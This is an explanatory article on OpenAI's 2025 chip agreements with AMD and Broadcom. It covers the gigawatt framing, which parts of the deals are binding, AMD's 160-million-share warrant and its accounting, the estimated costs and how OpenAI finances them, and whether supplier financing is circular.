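# OpenAI's 2025 chip agreements with AMD and Broadcom

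## What OpenAI agreed with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced two agreements for chips to train and run its AI models. On 6 October it said it would deploy 6 gigawatts of processors from the American chip company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). On 13 October it announced a further 10 gigawatts of chips of its own design, which it was developing with Broadcom, another American chip company. The companies measured the amount of hardware in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electrical power. That month, they disclosed a binding order for only 1 GW of the combined 16 GW.

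AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors and competes with Nvidia, whose chips ran most of the world's AI workloads in 2025. Broadcom, based in Palo Alto, became known for networking hardware, the switches and links that carry data between computers. It also helps large technology companies turn their own chip designs into products, the best known of which is Google's TPU.

Under the plan, AMD provides GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel and that AMD sells to many customers. Broadcom provides custom accelerators, AI chips designed for one company's workloads, in this case OpenAI's. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in December 2025 that a company with its own chip can build the operations its models need into the circuits and choose how much memory goes with them, whereas a company that buys GPUs can adapt only its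 software, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

AI companies use such chips for training, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025) reported that OpenAI intended its own chips mainly for inference. The first, Jalapeño, which OpenAI unveiled in June 2026, is an inference chip.

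### Why the companies count chips in gigawatts

One gigawatt is about the capacity of a conventional nuclear power plant. Ten gigawatts would meet the needs of more than 8 million American households, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*. Engadget's *OpenAI is making its own AI chips with Broadcom's help* puts total US generating capacity at around 1,200 GW and OpenAI's expected capacity at the end of 2025 at 2 GW. Together, the two agreements would add eight times OpenAI's expected capacity.

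Power is a convenient unit for an agreement that covers several generations of chips. Tan told analysts in June 2026 that each new generation draws more electricity per chip, so a gigawatt supports fewer chips (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*). An order for a fixed number of chips would therefore require more power in 2029 than in 2026. Electricity is also scarce. Tan said on the same call that customers were ordering early because they had to secure power and buildings as well as chips, and with a figure in gigawatts they know how much power they need.

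Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of these agreements because they describe how much electricity the hardware uses, not how much computing it does. If later chips do more work per watt, which is a major reason for developing them, the last gigawatt under either agreement will give OpenAI more computing than the first.

It is also unclear whether the gigawatt figure covers only the power the chips use or the power of the whole site, including cooling, networking and losses in converting electricity. If it covers the whole site, the same figure means fewer chips. As a hypothetical example, if a site used 1.3 watts for every watt that reached its chips, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 0.77 GW of chips.

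It is unclear whether the gigawatts in the AMD agreement measure the power of the chips alone or of whole data centres. AMD told the US securities regulator that OpenAI would buy gigawatts "of AMD Instinct GPU products", which suggests the chips alone. In RTÉ's *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI*, however, AMD refers to a one-gigawatt facility, which suggests a whole site. According to the same article, the full 6 GW corresponds to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Even with a million GPUs, that would be six kilowatts for each, several times what a leading AI chip drew in 2025. Either the GPU count was imprecise or the 6 GW covered much more than the chips.

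### The AMD agreement

OpenAI and AMD signed their contract on 5 October 2025 and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2025) called it a "definitive agreement", the usual term for a final contract rather than an outline. It covers 6 GW over several generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs. The first gigawatt is to consist of the MI450 series, which was still in development, and deployment was to begin in the second half of 2026. The companies announced no date by which the first gigawatt or all six should be running. OpenAI had already worked with AMD on two earlier generations, the MI300X and the MI350X, and RTÉ noted that OpenAI had contributed to the design of the MI300X.

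AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that American companies must file after signing an important contract, states that OpenAI made "a binding commitment to purchase" the initial gigawatt of MI450 products. It describes no such commitment for the other five, although a reader of the press release could easily suppose that OpenAI had ordered all 6 GW. The filing deserves more weight where the two differ, because AMD filed its description of the contract under the ordinary liability rules of US securities law but only "furnished" the press release, which exempts the release from some of that liability.

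OpenAI can meet its commitment to buy the first gigawatt of GPUs directly or through its affiliates or third parties that the contract calls "Authorized Purchasers". For example, a cloud company could buy the GPUs and rent them to OpenAI.

AMD relies on an incentive for the other 5 GW. It gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI can earn all of them only if its purchases reach 6 GW and AMD's share price meets set targets. The text of the warrant describes it as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases". It would be odd to offer an incentive for purchases OpenAI already had to make, so this wording fits the reading that the later gigawatts are optional. The warrant expires on 5 October 2030, which gives OpenAI a reason, though not an obligation, to finish buying by then.

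AMD attached the warrant, an agreement on registering the shares and the press release to its filing, but not the purchase agreement. Neither company published a price. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said only that the partnership should bring "tens of billions of dollars in revenue".

### The Broadcom agreement

Under the second agreement, OpenAI designs the accelerators and the systems around them, and the two companies develop and deploy them together, according to Broadcom (2025). Broadcom was to start deploying racks, the cabinets that hold the chips and their networking, in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The racks would go to OpenAI's sites and partners' data centres. Bass and Ghaffary pointed out that Broadcom would not provide the data centres.

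The networking matters to Broadcom almost as much as the chips. A large AI model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. Engineers call the links between chips inside a rack "scale-up" and the links between racks "scale-out". OpenAI's racks were to use Broadcom's Ethernet equipment for both. Ethernet is an open networking standard, and the usual alternative for joining large groups of AI chips was Nvidia's InfiniBand equipment, so the deal took networking business from Nvidia as well as chip business.

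OpenAI and Broadcom said in their joint announcement that they had "long-standing agreements on the co-development and supply" of the accelerators and had signed a term sheet to deploy racks containing the accelerators and Broadcom's networking. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before the parties write the full contract, and it usually leaves them free to withdraw. The companies did not use the phrase "definitive agreement", which had appeared in the AMD announcement a week earlier. They also did not disclose a price or how many chips the older supply agreements obliged anyone to buy. Bass and Ghaffary reported that OpenAI said the deal involved no investment and no shares.

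When Broadcom presented its results on 11 December 2025, analysts pressed Tan on how firm the agreement was. Tan answered cautiously, according to AlphaStreet's transcript, calling the 10 GW "an agreement and alignment of where we're headed" and saying it would come "more like '27, '28, '29" than in 2026, when Broadcom did not expect much. This was compatible with the October timetable, since a start in late 2026 can be small, but it moved nearly all of the volume to 2027–2029.

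Later in the call, another analyst asked whether the agreement was non-binding, "similar to the agreements with both NVIDIA and AMD". The comparison was not quite right, because OpenAI's commitment to AMD was binding for the first gigawatt. Tan neither confirmed nor denied that the Broadcom agreement was non-binding. He repeated that the announcement was an agreement "to be aligned on developing 10 gigawatts" between 2027 and 2029. He said the programme to develop the chip was separate, was at a very advanced stage, and would have "a committed element". Tan would not say whether OpenAI was the unnamed customer that had just placed a $1 billion order for delivery in late 2026.

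In June 2026, on a call transcribed by MarketBeat, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had "a contractual commitment" for 1.3 GW to be deployed in 2027, which would count towards the 10 GW. This is the firmest public statement about the Broadcom agreement, but Tan did not explain whether OpenAI must buy that much, Broadcom must supply it, or both.

Broadcom's role had also narrowed by then. In October 2025 it planned to deploy whole racks, but when asked in June whether it was selling racks or chips, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips." Some of the remaining work seems to have gone to Celestica, which assembles computer systems. Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres* lists Celestica as a partner in developing Jalapeño and includes rack integration in the joint work.

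The most recent figures come from Broadcom's earnings call of 2 September 2026. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* provides the English text with a Chinese translation. Tan said that the 1.3 GW for 2027 was on track and that Broadcom had "line of sight" for OpenAI to deploy more than 5 GW in 2028, using Jalapeño and its successor. The successor was close to tape-out, when engineers send a finished design to the factory, and a third generation was in development. "Line of sight" is a sales forecast, which is weaker than the contractual commitment for 2027. If both figures hold, somewhat less than 4 GW would remain for 2029.

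The table sets the two agreements side by side.

| | AMD | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 6 GW of GPUs | 10 GW of custom accelerators |
| Who designs the chips | AMD | OpenAI, with Broadcom as development partner |
| What is binding, as far as the companies have disclosed | Purchase of the first 1 GW, by OpenAI or through others | In October 2025, no stated quantity; since June 2026, 1.3 GW for 2027 |
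| Announced start | Second half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
| Announced end | None | End of 2029 |
| Equity | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | None |
| Disclosed price | None | None |

Based on these disclosures, firm commitments cover 2.3 of the 16 GW, or about a seventh. The true share could be higher, because both sets of contracts remain largely unpublished.

### Why OpenAI wanted several suppliers

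OpenAI explained the two agreements mainly by how much computing capacity it wanted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the Broadcom announcement that OpenAI's own accelerators would add to a "broader ecosystem of partners all building the capacity required" (OpenAI, 2025). Bass and Ghaffary reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called 10 GW "a drop in the bucket compared to where we need to go". Altman had reportedly set employees a target of 250 GW within eight years. At that scale, a new supplier adds to the existing ones rather than replacing them. Nvidia had announced a plan in September to supply OpenAI with at least 10 GW, and a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the AMD deal changed none of OpenAI's existing computing plans.

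OpenAI said it also wanted to design its own chip for efficiency, by building what it had learned from developing models directly into the hardware. Altman said on the company's podcast that OpenAI was rethinking everything from the transistors up to the moment when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and that this would bring "much better performance, faster models, cheaper models". The AMD agreement gives OpenAI less influence over the hardware. The two companies agreed to share technical expertise and adjust their product plans to each other, but AMD's GPUs still have to suit its other customers.

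Reporters most often cite a wish to depend less on Nvidia as OpenAI's motive. Neither announcement gives that motive or mentions Nvidia, but it is plausible. RTÉ described Nvidia's processors as costly and in limited supply, and grouped OpenAI with Google and Amazon, which had developed their own chips partly for that reason. It also reported that Microsoft and Meta had faced delays with their custom chips or ended up with chips slower than Nvidia's. OpenAI had never made a chip before, so ordering GPUs from AMD, which had already shipped several generations of them, gave it a fallback if its own design was late.

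## How AMD's share warrant for OpenAI works

AMD issued the warrant on 5 October 2025, the day it signed the purchase agreement. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares, which would cost OpenAI $1.6 million in total. *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) values the shares at about $72.6 billion, based on AMD's closing price of $453.46 on 23 November 2026. OpenAI could not yet buy any of them then.

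### What has to happen before OpenAI receives shares

Under the contract, AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), shares must vest and then become exercisable before OpenAI can buy them.

Vesting depends partly on OpenAI's purchases, and all 160 million shares can vest only once those reach 6 GW. According to the summary in AMD's regulatory filing, the first portion, or tranche, vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450 GPUs, which OpenAI has already committed to buy. The press release from AMD and OpenAI instead ties this tranche to the "initial 1 gigawatt deployment", which could come months after delivery because the GPUs must first be installed and connected to power. The filing describes the terms more reliably, so the first tranche probably vests after delivery.

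Purchases by OpenAI's affiliates and Authorized Purchasers also count toward vesting, so OpenAI could in principle earn the whole warrant without paying AMD for any GPUs. For example, if an Authorized Purchaser were a cloud company that bought the GPUs and rented them to OpenAI, OpenAI would still earn the shares.

Vesting also depends on AMD's share price. The price target rises with each tranche, reaching $600 for the last, which Tom's Hardware noted is more than three times the share price before the announcement. Even if OpenAI buys all 6 GW, part of the warrant will not vest unless AMD's shares rise enough. AMD also mentions separate "stock performance thresholds" but does not explain them. They may require AMD's shares to outperform a market index.

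OpenAI can exercise a vested tranche only after "certain other technical and commercial conditions" are met. These could range from how well the GPUs perform to whether OpenAI has paid its bills. AMD redacted the vesting schedule and the list of exercise conditions from the public copy of the contract, so outsiders do not know how many tranches there are, what the price targets below $600 are, or whether AMD's shares must stay at a target for some time or only reach it. Scott describes the final tranche as the largest, but neither AMD's summary nor the public copy gives tranche sizes.

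### Expiry, transfer and sale

When the warrant expires on 5 October 2030, OpenAI loses its right to any shares that are not yet exercisable, even if they have vested. The same happens earlier if AMD ends the purchase agreement for cause, which usually means a serious breach by the other side. In both cases, OpenAI does not lose shares that are already exercisable, because the contract treats it as having exercised its right to them on that day.

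OpenAI can pay for the shares in cash or give up a few of them instead, an option known as cashless exercise. The contract sets the number it would then receive at

X = Y(A − B) / A

where Y is the number of shares it exercises, A is AMD's average share price over the previous five trading days and B is the one-cent purchase price. With A at $467 and Y at 160 million, OpenAI would give up about 3,400 shares and keep the rest. The purchase price is so low that the choice hardly matters.

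Until it exercises the warrant, OpenAI has no vote at AMD's shareholder meetings and no right to dividends. It cannot sell the warrant without AMD's consent, but it may transfer it to its parent company or that company's subsidiaries. OpenAI could also transfer the warrant to institutional investors or its own shareholders, except any that AMD reasonably considers competitors, if its lawyers advised that the AMD stake might bring OpenAI under the rules for investment funds. Under the US Investment Company Act of 1940, those rules can apply to a company whose assets consist largely of securities.

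The transfer rules are much looser once AMD has issued the shares. AMD agreed that OpenAI may sell them "at any time", subject to securities law, and the transfer terms contain no minimum holding period. OpenAI needs AMD's consent to sell directly to anyone on a list of restricted buyers. AMD has also withheld this list, which probably names competitors. OpenAI must give five business days' notice of a private sale of 10 million shares or more. Neither rule applies to ordinary sales on the stock market, where OpenAI would not know who was buying.

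On 23 November 2026, AMD registered up to 336.9 million shares for resale, as Scott reported. The total includes the 160 million shares under OpenAI's warrant and another 160 million under a matching warrant that AMD gave Meta, the owner of Facebook, in February 2026. Once holders have their shares, registration makes it easier to sell them to the public. It does not create the shares or let OpenAI buy them any sooner, and AMD would receive nothing from the resale.

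### What the shares are worth

OpenAI and AMD agreed that, for US income tax purposes, the warrant gives rise to "a sales discount or allowance in respect of the supply of product" and is not payment for services. This also describes the warrant's economic effect, since AMD sells GPUs at one price and gives back part of that price in shares.

AMD promised OpenAI a fixed number of shares, so the size of the discount depends on AMD's share price. Unlike the seller in an ordinary discount, AMD can't know in advance how much it is giving up. The table shows the value of the whole warrant at three share prices. The last column is calculated as if the shares were spread evenly over 6 GW, but the actual tranches may be uneven.

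| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Average per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| About $165, before the agreement | $26 billion | $4.4 billion |
| $467, on 2 November 2026 | $75 billion | $12.4 billion |
| $600, the final target | $96 billion | $16 billion |

Suppose, for illustration, that AMD charged $20 billion for each gigawatt of GPUs. The average discount would be 22% at the first share price, 62% at the second and 80% at the third, although the GPUs and what AMD charges for them would stay the same. A higher AMD share price makes existing shareholders richer but also makes each sale to OpenAI cost them more.

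The middle row overstates what OpenAI could have collected in November 2026. The last tranche could not vest with AMD's share price at $467, however much OpenAI had bought. OpenAI could own all 160 million shares at $467 only if the price had earlier reached $600.

On 29 October 2026, AMD's share price was about $566, within 6% of the final target. It fell 10.88% the next day and another 7.52% on 2 November, the next trading day, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The two falls reduced the value of 160 million shares by about $16 billion.

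The price targets also weaken OpenAI's incentive to buy when AMD needs the orders. If AMD's share price fell a long way because its GPUs were selling badly, OpenAI would have little chance of earning the later tranches and so less reason to order more. The incentive is strongest when AMD is already doing well, because the warrant is then worth the most.

### Dilution

AMD pays for the discount by issuing new shares, so its shareholders bear the cost through dilution, a fall in their percentage ownership. AMD had about 1.64 billion shares in early November 2026. Adding 160 million would bring the total to 1.8 billion, of which OpenAI would own about 8.9%. An investor who held 1% of AMD before would hold 0.91% afterwards. The share count rose from 1.63 billion on 30 January 2026, according to AMD (2026), to 1.66 billion on 18 November, which would make OpenAI's stake 8.8%. If Meta also earned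 all its shares, the two customers would together own about 16% of AMD.

Existing shareholders do not necessarily lose money by owning a smaller percentage of AMD. Since OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, they break even if the agreement makes AMD about 9.7% more valuable than it would otherwise have been (160 million divided by 1.66 billion), and gain if the increase is larger. It is difficult to know what AMD would have been worth without the agreement.

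### How AMD accounts for the warrant

The warrant first affected AMD's reported profit in the third quarter of 2026, which ended on 26 September. AMD recorded a non-cash charge of $1.097 billion for customer warrants, according to Colliander (2026) in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, a report for the Swedish business site Realtid. The charge covers the warrants held by both OpenAI and Meta.

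AMD recorded the charge in that quarter because deliveries under the agreements were beginning. The charge was tiny compared with the market value of the shares, presumably because AMD recognises the cost gradually, as customers earn the shares by taking GPUs.

AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its own share price. As Colliander pointed out, the result can look backwards, because the agreements cost more on paper as AMD's shares rise. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts in November that she expected the quarterly revaluations to grow.

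International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) reported that the charge came to 66 cents a share. AMD earned $1.46 a share under standard accounting rules and $2.09 on its own adjusted measure, which excludes the charge. The difference is 63 cents, so the warrants account for all of it and the other adjustments nearly cancel out.

AMD has a weaker case for excluding the warrant from adjusted profit than companies usually have for excluding non-cash items. Companies often exclude these items on the grounds that they are of little use in judging how the business is running. But if the warrant is a discount on GPUs, as AMD and OpenAI agreed to treat it for tax, it is part of the cost of making the sale. The adjusted figure includes the profit on GPUs sold to OpenAI and Meta but omits at least some of what AMD gave those customers for buying them.

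Although AMD has recorded a charge, it stated in its quarterly filing that no warrant shares had vested or become exercisable by 26 September 2026, according to International Business Times. In the registration of 23 November, it added that it did not expect either warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of 18 November, that is, by 17 January 2027. This does not rule out that a tranche vested in the autumn, since it covers only exercise. But that is unlikely, because the first tranche requires a full gigawatt of MI450 GPUs, which AMD only began to ship in the third quarter, and Hu said AMD would give more guidance on the timing during 2027.

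### Whether the warrant was worth granting

AMD's shareholders could object that the company should be able to sell its GPUs for cash without also giving away almost a tenth of itself. AMD and OpenAI both described demand for AI computing as enormous, and Nvidia, the leading supplier, could not meet all of it.

AMD says publicly that the warrant serves "to further align strategic interests". OpenAI makes the most money if it buys many GPUs and AMD's share price rises, so it has a reason to help the GPUs succeed, for example by adapting its software to them. This argument has some force before the shares vest but less afterwards, because OpenAI can sell the shares as soon as it receives them.

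The contract describes the warrant as "a material inducement for OpenAI to enter into the Supply Agreement". AMD thus acknowledged in writing that it had offered the shares to win the order. Lawyers use such phrases routinely, however, so the wording does not prove that OpenAI would have refused to sign without the shares. AMD had strong reason to want the order in October 2025. The MI450 was not yet finished, and a commitment from OpenAI could persuade other buyers that AMD's GPUs were a safe choice.

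Defenders of the warrant also point out that it costs shareholders nothing if the agreement fails. As Scott puts it, they "absorb pain only when AMD is also winning". Scott is right about the conditions, which answers the fear that AMD might give away shares and get no sales. But it does not answer the original objection, because if OpenAI would have bought the same GPUs anyway, AMD's shareholders would have gained more without the warrant.

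The warrant's price targets reward OpenAI for growth in AMD's share price, whether or not OpenAI's purchases caused it. By 2 November 2026 AMD's shares had risen to 2.8 times their level before the agreement, although deliveries of the MI450 had barely begun. Some of that rise came from the agreement itself, since the shares jumped when it was announced. But AMD had other sources of growth, including the Meta agreement and its server processors. EconoTimes reported that AMD credited both those processors and the launch of the MI450 for the near-doubling of its data-centre revenue in the third quarter.

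In comments to Reuters that Colliander quoted, Bob O'Donnell, chief analyst at Technalysis Research, attributed some of AMD's sales partly to the incentives but gave more weight to pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia. That demand is a good reason to expect AMD's GPUs to sell, but it also supports the shareholders' complaint, because buyers who badly want an alternative should need less incentive to buy.

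Competition for the largest customers may have left AMD with less choice than this suggests. Colliander lists two similar deals. The chip company Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell, another chip designer, gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. A few AI companies place orders so large that they can ask for shares in the supplier as well as its chips. AMD's decision to offer Meta the same number of shares four months later fits this explanation. The Meta offer also shows a drawback of the first warrant that does not appear in its terms, which is that the next big customer could ask for the same.

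It is fairest to judge the warrant by what AMD knew when it signed. The shares were then worth $26 billion at most, and much less after allowing for the chance that OpenAI would not buy 6 GW or that AMD's share price would never reach $600. That was a defensible price for a company trying to win its first very large AI customer with an unfinished product. The warrant looks far more generous given the $75 billion figure from November 2026, but AMD's shareholders had by then gained several times that amount.

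## Who pays for the chips, and whether the financing is circular

In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and announced plans for 16 GW of chips that would probably cost more than $400 billion. It can't pay for them out of its income, so it depends on other companies to buy much of the hardware and on lenders to fund it. Some of the help comes from chip suppliers, which critics call circular financing because the suppliers give money, credit or shares to a customer that buys their products.

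### What 16 gigawatts would cost

Neither AMD nor Broadcom has published a price, so estimates have to rely on other deals. The best guide to Broadcom's price is a deal for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion to supply Anthropic with "more than 1 gigawatt" of Broadcom hardware (Apollo, 2026), which works out to slightly under $35 billion per gigawatt.

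Anthropic's financing pays for chips and not for buildings, 张 explains in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic leases its data centres separately. Its chips are Google's TPUs, and OpenAI's own design may cost more or less, though one report hints that the price is similar. In October 2026, 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for the chips it had developed with OpenAI. If that money is for the 1.3 GW due in 2027, which is a guess, the price is at least $38 billion per gigawatt.

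AMD's GPUs may be much cheaper. Meta can buy up to $60 billion of AMD's AI chips over five years, Colliander reported, and its agreement covers 6 GW, like OpenAI's. That comes to $10 billion per gigawatt. AMD's forecast of "tens of billions" in revenue from OpenAI suggests a total under $100 billion, or less than $17 billion per gigawatt. But both figures may leave out purchases late in the agreements, so the table uses $10 billion per gigawatt as the low estimate for AMD and Broadcom's $35 billion as the high one.

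Buildings, cooling and power equipment add to the cost of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. That leaves $15–25 billion per gigawatt for everything else.

| | AMD, 6 GW | Broadcom, 10 GW | Both, 16 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $60–210 billion | $350 billion | $410–560 billion |
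| Buildings, cooling, power equipment and the rest | $90–150 billion | $150–250 billion | $240–400 billion |
| Total | $150–360 billion | $500–600 billion | $650–960 billion |

These totals exclude the electricity itself. They also assume that a gigawatt refers to the power used by a whole site. If it referred to the chips alone, the totals would be higher.

The firm commitments are far smaller. Chips for the 2.3 GW that the companies have disclosed as binding would cost roughly $56–81 billion.

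### What OpenAI can afford

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about 2.6 times its revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its revenue has since grown quickly, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI expects about $35 billion for the whole year and $105 billion for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). To reach the 2027 figure, its average quarterly revenue that year would have to be 2.6 times what it was in the third quarter of 2026.

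OpenAI's costs have also grown. It made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including stock-based compensation. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast.

At Anthropic's price, the 1.3 GW of Broadcom chips due in 2027 would cost about $45 billion. If OpenAI bought them outright, they would account for nearly a third of the roughly $145 billion it expects to spend that year (its revenue plus its cash burn). OpenAI would also have to pay for AMD's GPUs and its existing cloud contracts.

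OpenAI has covered its losses by selling shares. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). If the investors pay all of it, that is more than the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026 and 2027 combined. Raising more has become harder. By December OpenAI had cut its next funding round to $20 billion and still had not closed it, Dina reported. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

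According to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), OpenAI projected in a July 2026 presentation that it would use up $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, most of it, about $193 billion, falls in 2028–2030, when Broadcom expects to deliver most of its 10 GW. OpenAI expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, ten times its 2026 level.

OpenAI's own figure for total spending on computing fell sharply after late 2025 and then rose again. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The presentation that Stan describes had $856 billion. In September the *New York Times* again reported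 about $750 billion, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* (鲍 and 张).

These figures are hard to compare. Stan points out that the $856 billion includes infrastructure as well as computing power, so part of the rise may come from a wider definition. The figures also cover different periods. The $1.4 trillion of November 2025 averages $175 billion a year and the $856 billion averages $171 billion, so on an annual basis the cut OpenAI announced in February had almost disappeared five months later.

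The estimated cost of the full 16 GW is about equal to this whole budget. 鲍 and 张 report that OpenAI has also promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft's cloud business and $138 billion over eight years with Amazon's. Some of these sums may overlap, because a cloud company's data centre could house AMD's GPUs or OpenAI's own chips. Even so, OpenAI would probably have to pay for much of the hardware after 2030 or take less than 16 GW to stay within its budget.

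### How the money reaches AMD and Broadcom

OpenAI can pay its suppliers directly, but renting the chips requires less cash up front. A cloud company borrows money, buys the chips and recovers the cost from OpenAI's rent over several years. In November 2026, TensorWave, a Las Vegas cloud company that runs only AMD hardware, agreed to supply OpenAI this way for six years. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that it is the first specialist AI cloud that OpenAI and AMD have publicly named as a provider under their agreement. The companies did not disclose the contract's value.

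Renting moves the debt to another company, which helps explain why OpenAI's projected use of cash to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May 2026 to $278 billion in July while its computing budget rose. Stan notes that partners finance much of the construction. Those partners are under strain too. Oracle has contracts to provide OpenAI with 6 GW of data-centre capacity, most of it still in development, and plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares. Another cloud company, CoreWeave, spent $5.7 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026, according to 鲍 and 张.

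OpenAI may finance its custom accelerators through a platform that Broadcom set up with Apollo and Blackstone. The platform is meant to fund more than 20 GW of Broadcom-based computing by the end of 2028, and Apollo names OpenAI as one of the intended customers. The platform's first deal was the $35 billion one for Anthropic.

In that deal, the lenders fund a company that exists only to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. The company repays the lenders from Anthropic's rent. If Anthropic stops paying and selling the chips does not raise enough to repay the senior debt, which is repaid first, Broadcom makes up the difference. This promise let the company borrow $24 billion at about 5.75%, 张 reports. It had to offer 8.5% on $4.5 billion of junior debt that Broadcom did not back. Broadcom's risk shrinks as the company pays off the senior debt over five years.

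Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion in cash when it took on this risk. The rating agency S&P judged the guarantee would slightly weaken Broadcom's credit. A person who had spoken to Broadcom's executives said Hock Tan was still wary of such guarantees in March 2026. But Nvidia was already using similar methods to sell its chips, and Broadcom risked falling behind.

SiliconANGLE reported that in August Broadcom was seeking up to $100 billion more for chip purchases and might guarantee part of it. The October report of more than $50 billion in debt for OpenAI's chips named Apollo and Blackstone as possible lenders. It is unclear whether Broadcom would guarantee that debt too. Lenders have more reason to ask for a guarantee with OpenAI than they had with Anthropic, because OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about 24 times Anthropic's $567 million.

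### Which suppliers finance their customers

Nvidia's support for OpenAI is the best-known case. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which could spend the money on Nvidia's chips. The plan became a $30 billion stake in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nvidia also agreed to spend up to $105 billion on a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI is to lease.

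Amazon gets less attention in this debate, although it invested $50 billion, more than Nvidia did. OpenAI's cloud contract with Amazon includes 2 GW of Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to OpenAI, supplied $80 billion of the $110 billion in funding that OpenAI announced in February.

The table compares the deals by what the supplier provides and what it would lose if the customer failed.

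| Supplier and customer | What the supplier provides | What the supplier would lose if the customer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion for a stake in OpenAI | Its investment and future sales |
| AMD and Anthropic (July 2026) | A commitment to invest in Anthropic | Whatever it had invested, and future sales |
| AMD and OpenAI | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Future sales, but no shares that OpenAI had not yet earned |
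| AMD and Meta | Up to 160 million AMD shares | The same |
| Cerebras and OpenAI | Warrants, in return for a $20 billion commitment | Future sales |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | A guarantee on senior debt | Any shortfall after the sale of the chips, and future sales |

AMD also supports OpenAI indirectly. Its venture arm owns part of TensorWave, which buys AMD's GPUs and rents them to OpenAI. AMD's investment may have helped TensorWave get started, but it can cover only a small part of the cost of the chips. TensorWave raised $350 million from all its investors in June 2026, while chips for the 457 megawatts it has promised OpenAI would cost roughly $5–16 billion. Most of the money must come from elsewhere, probably from lenders who rely on OpenAI's six-year contract.

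OpenAI said its October 2025 agreement with Broadcom involved neither investment nor shares, so the agreement did not make the financing circular. That would change if Broadcom guaranteed debt for OpenAI's chips, as it did for Anthropic's. Broadcom would then be using its own credit to support a customer, and could lose money on chips it had already sold if the debt was not repaid.

### Whether AMD's agreement is circular

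AMD's agreement meets the definition of circular financing because AMD gives OpenAI shares for buying its GPUs. Whether AMD is therefore paying for its own sales depends on when OpenAI receives the shares.

The shares in AMD's warrant cannot pay for the first gigawatt, because they vest only after AMD has delivered it. OpenAI or a cloud company must find that money elsewhere. The shares could help pay for later gigawatts. At AMD's share price in late November 2026, the warrant is worth about $12 billion per gigawatt on average. If OpenAI sold that amount of shares after one gigawatt, it could pay for about a third of the next gigawatt's chips at Broadcom's price, or all of them at the price implied by Meta's agreement.

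The cash would come from the investors who bought the AMD shares from OpenAI, not from AMD. The effect is much the same as if AMD had sold new shares on the stock market and given the proceeds to OpenAI to spend on GPUs. AMD would record the GPU sales, and its shareholders would have paid for part of them through dilution.

The warrant also makes both companies depend on AMD's share price. When the price is rising, a large order from OpenAI can push it up further, which brings later tranches closer to vesting and gives OpenAI more to spend. But if investors lost confidence in AI, AMD's shares would probably fall, and OpenAI would get less from the warrant just as it found it harder to raise money.

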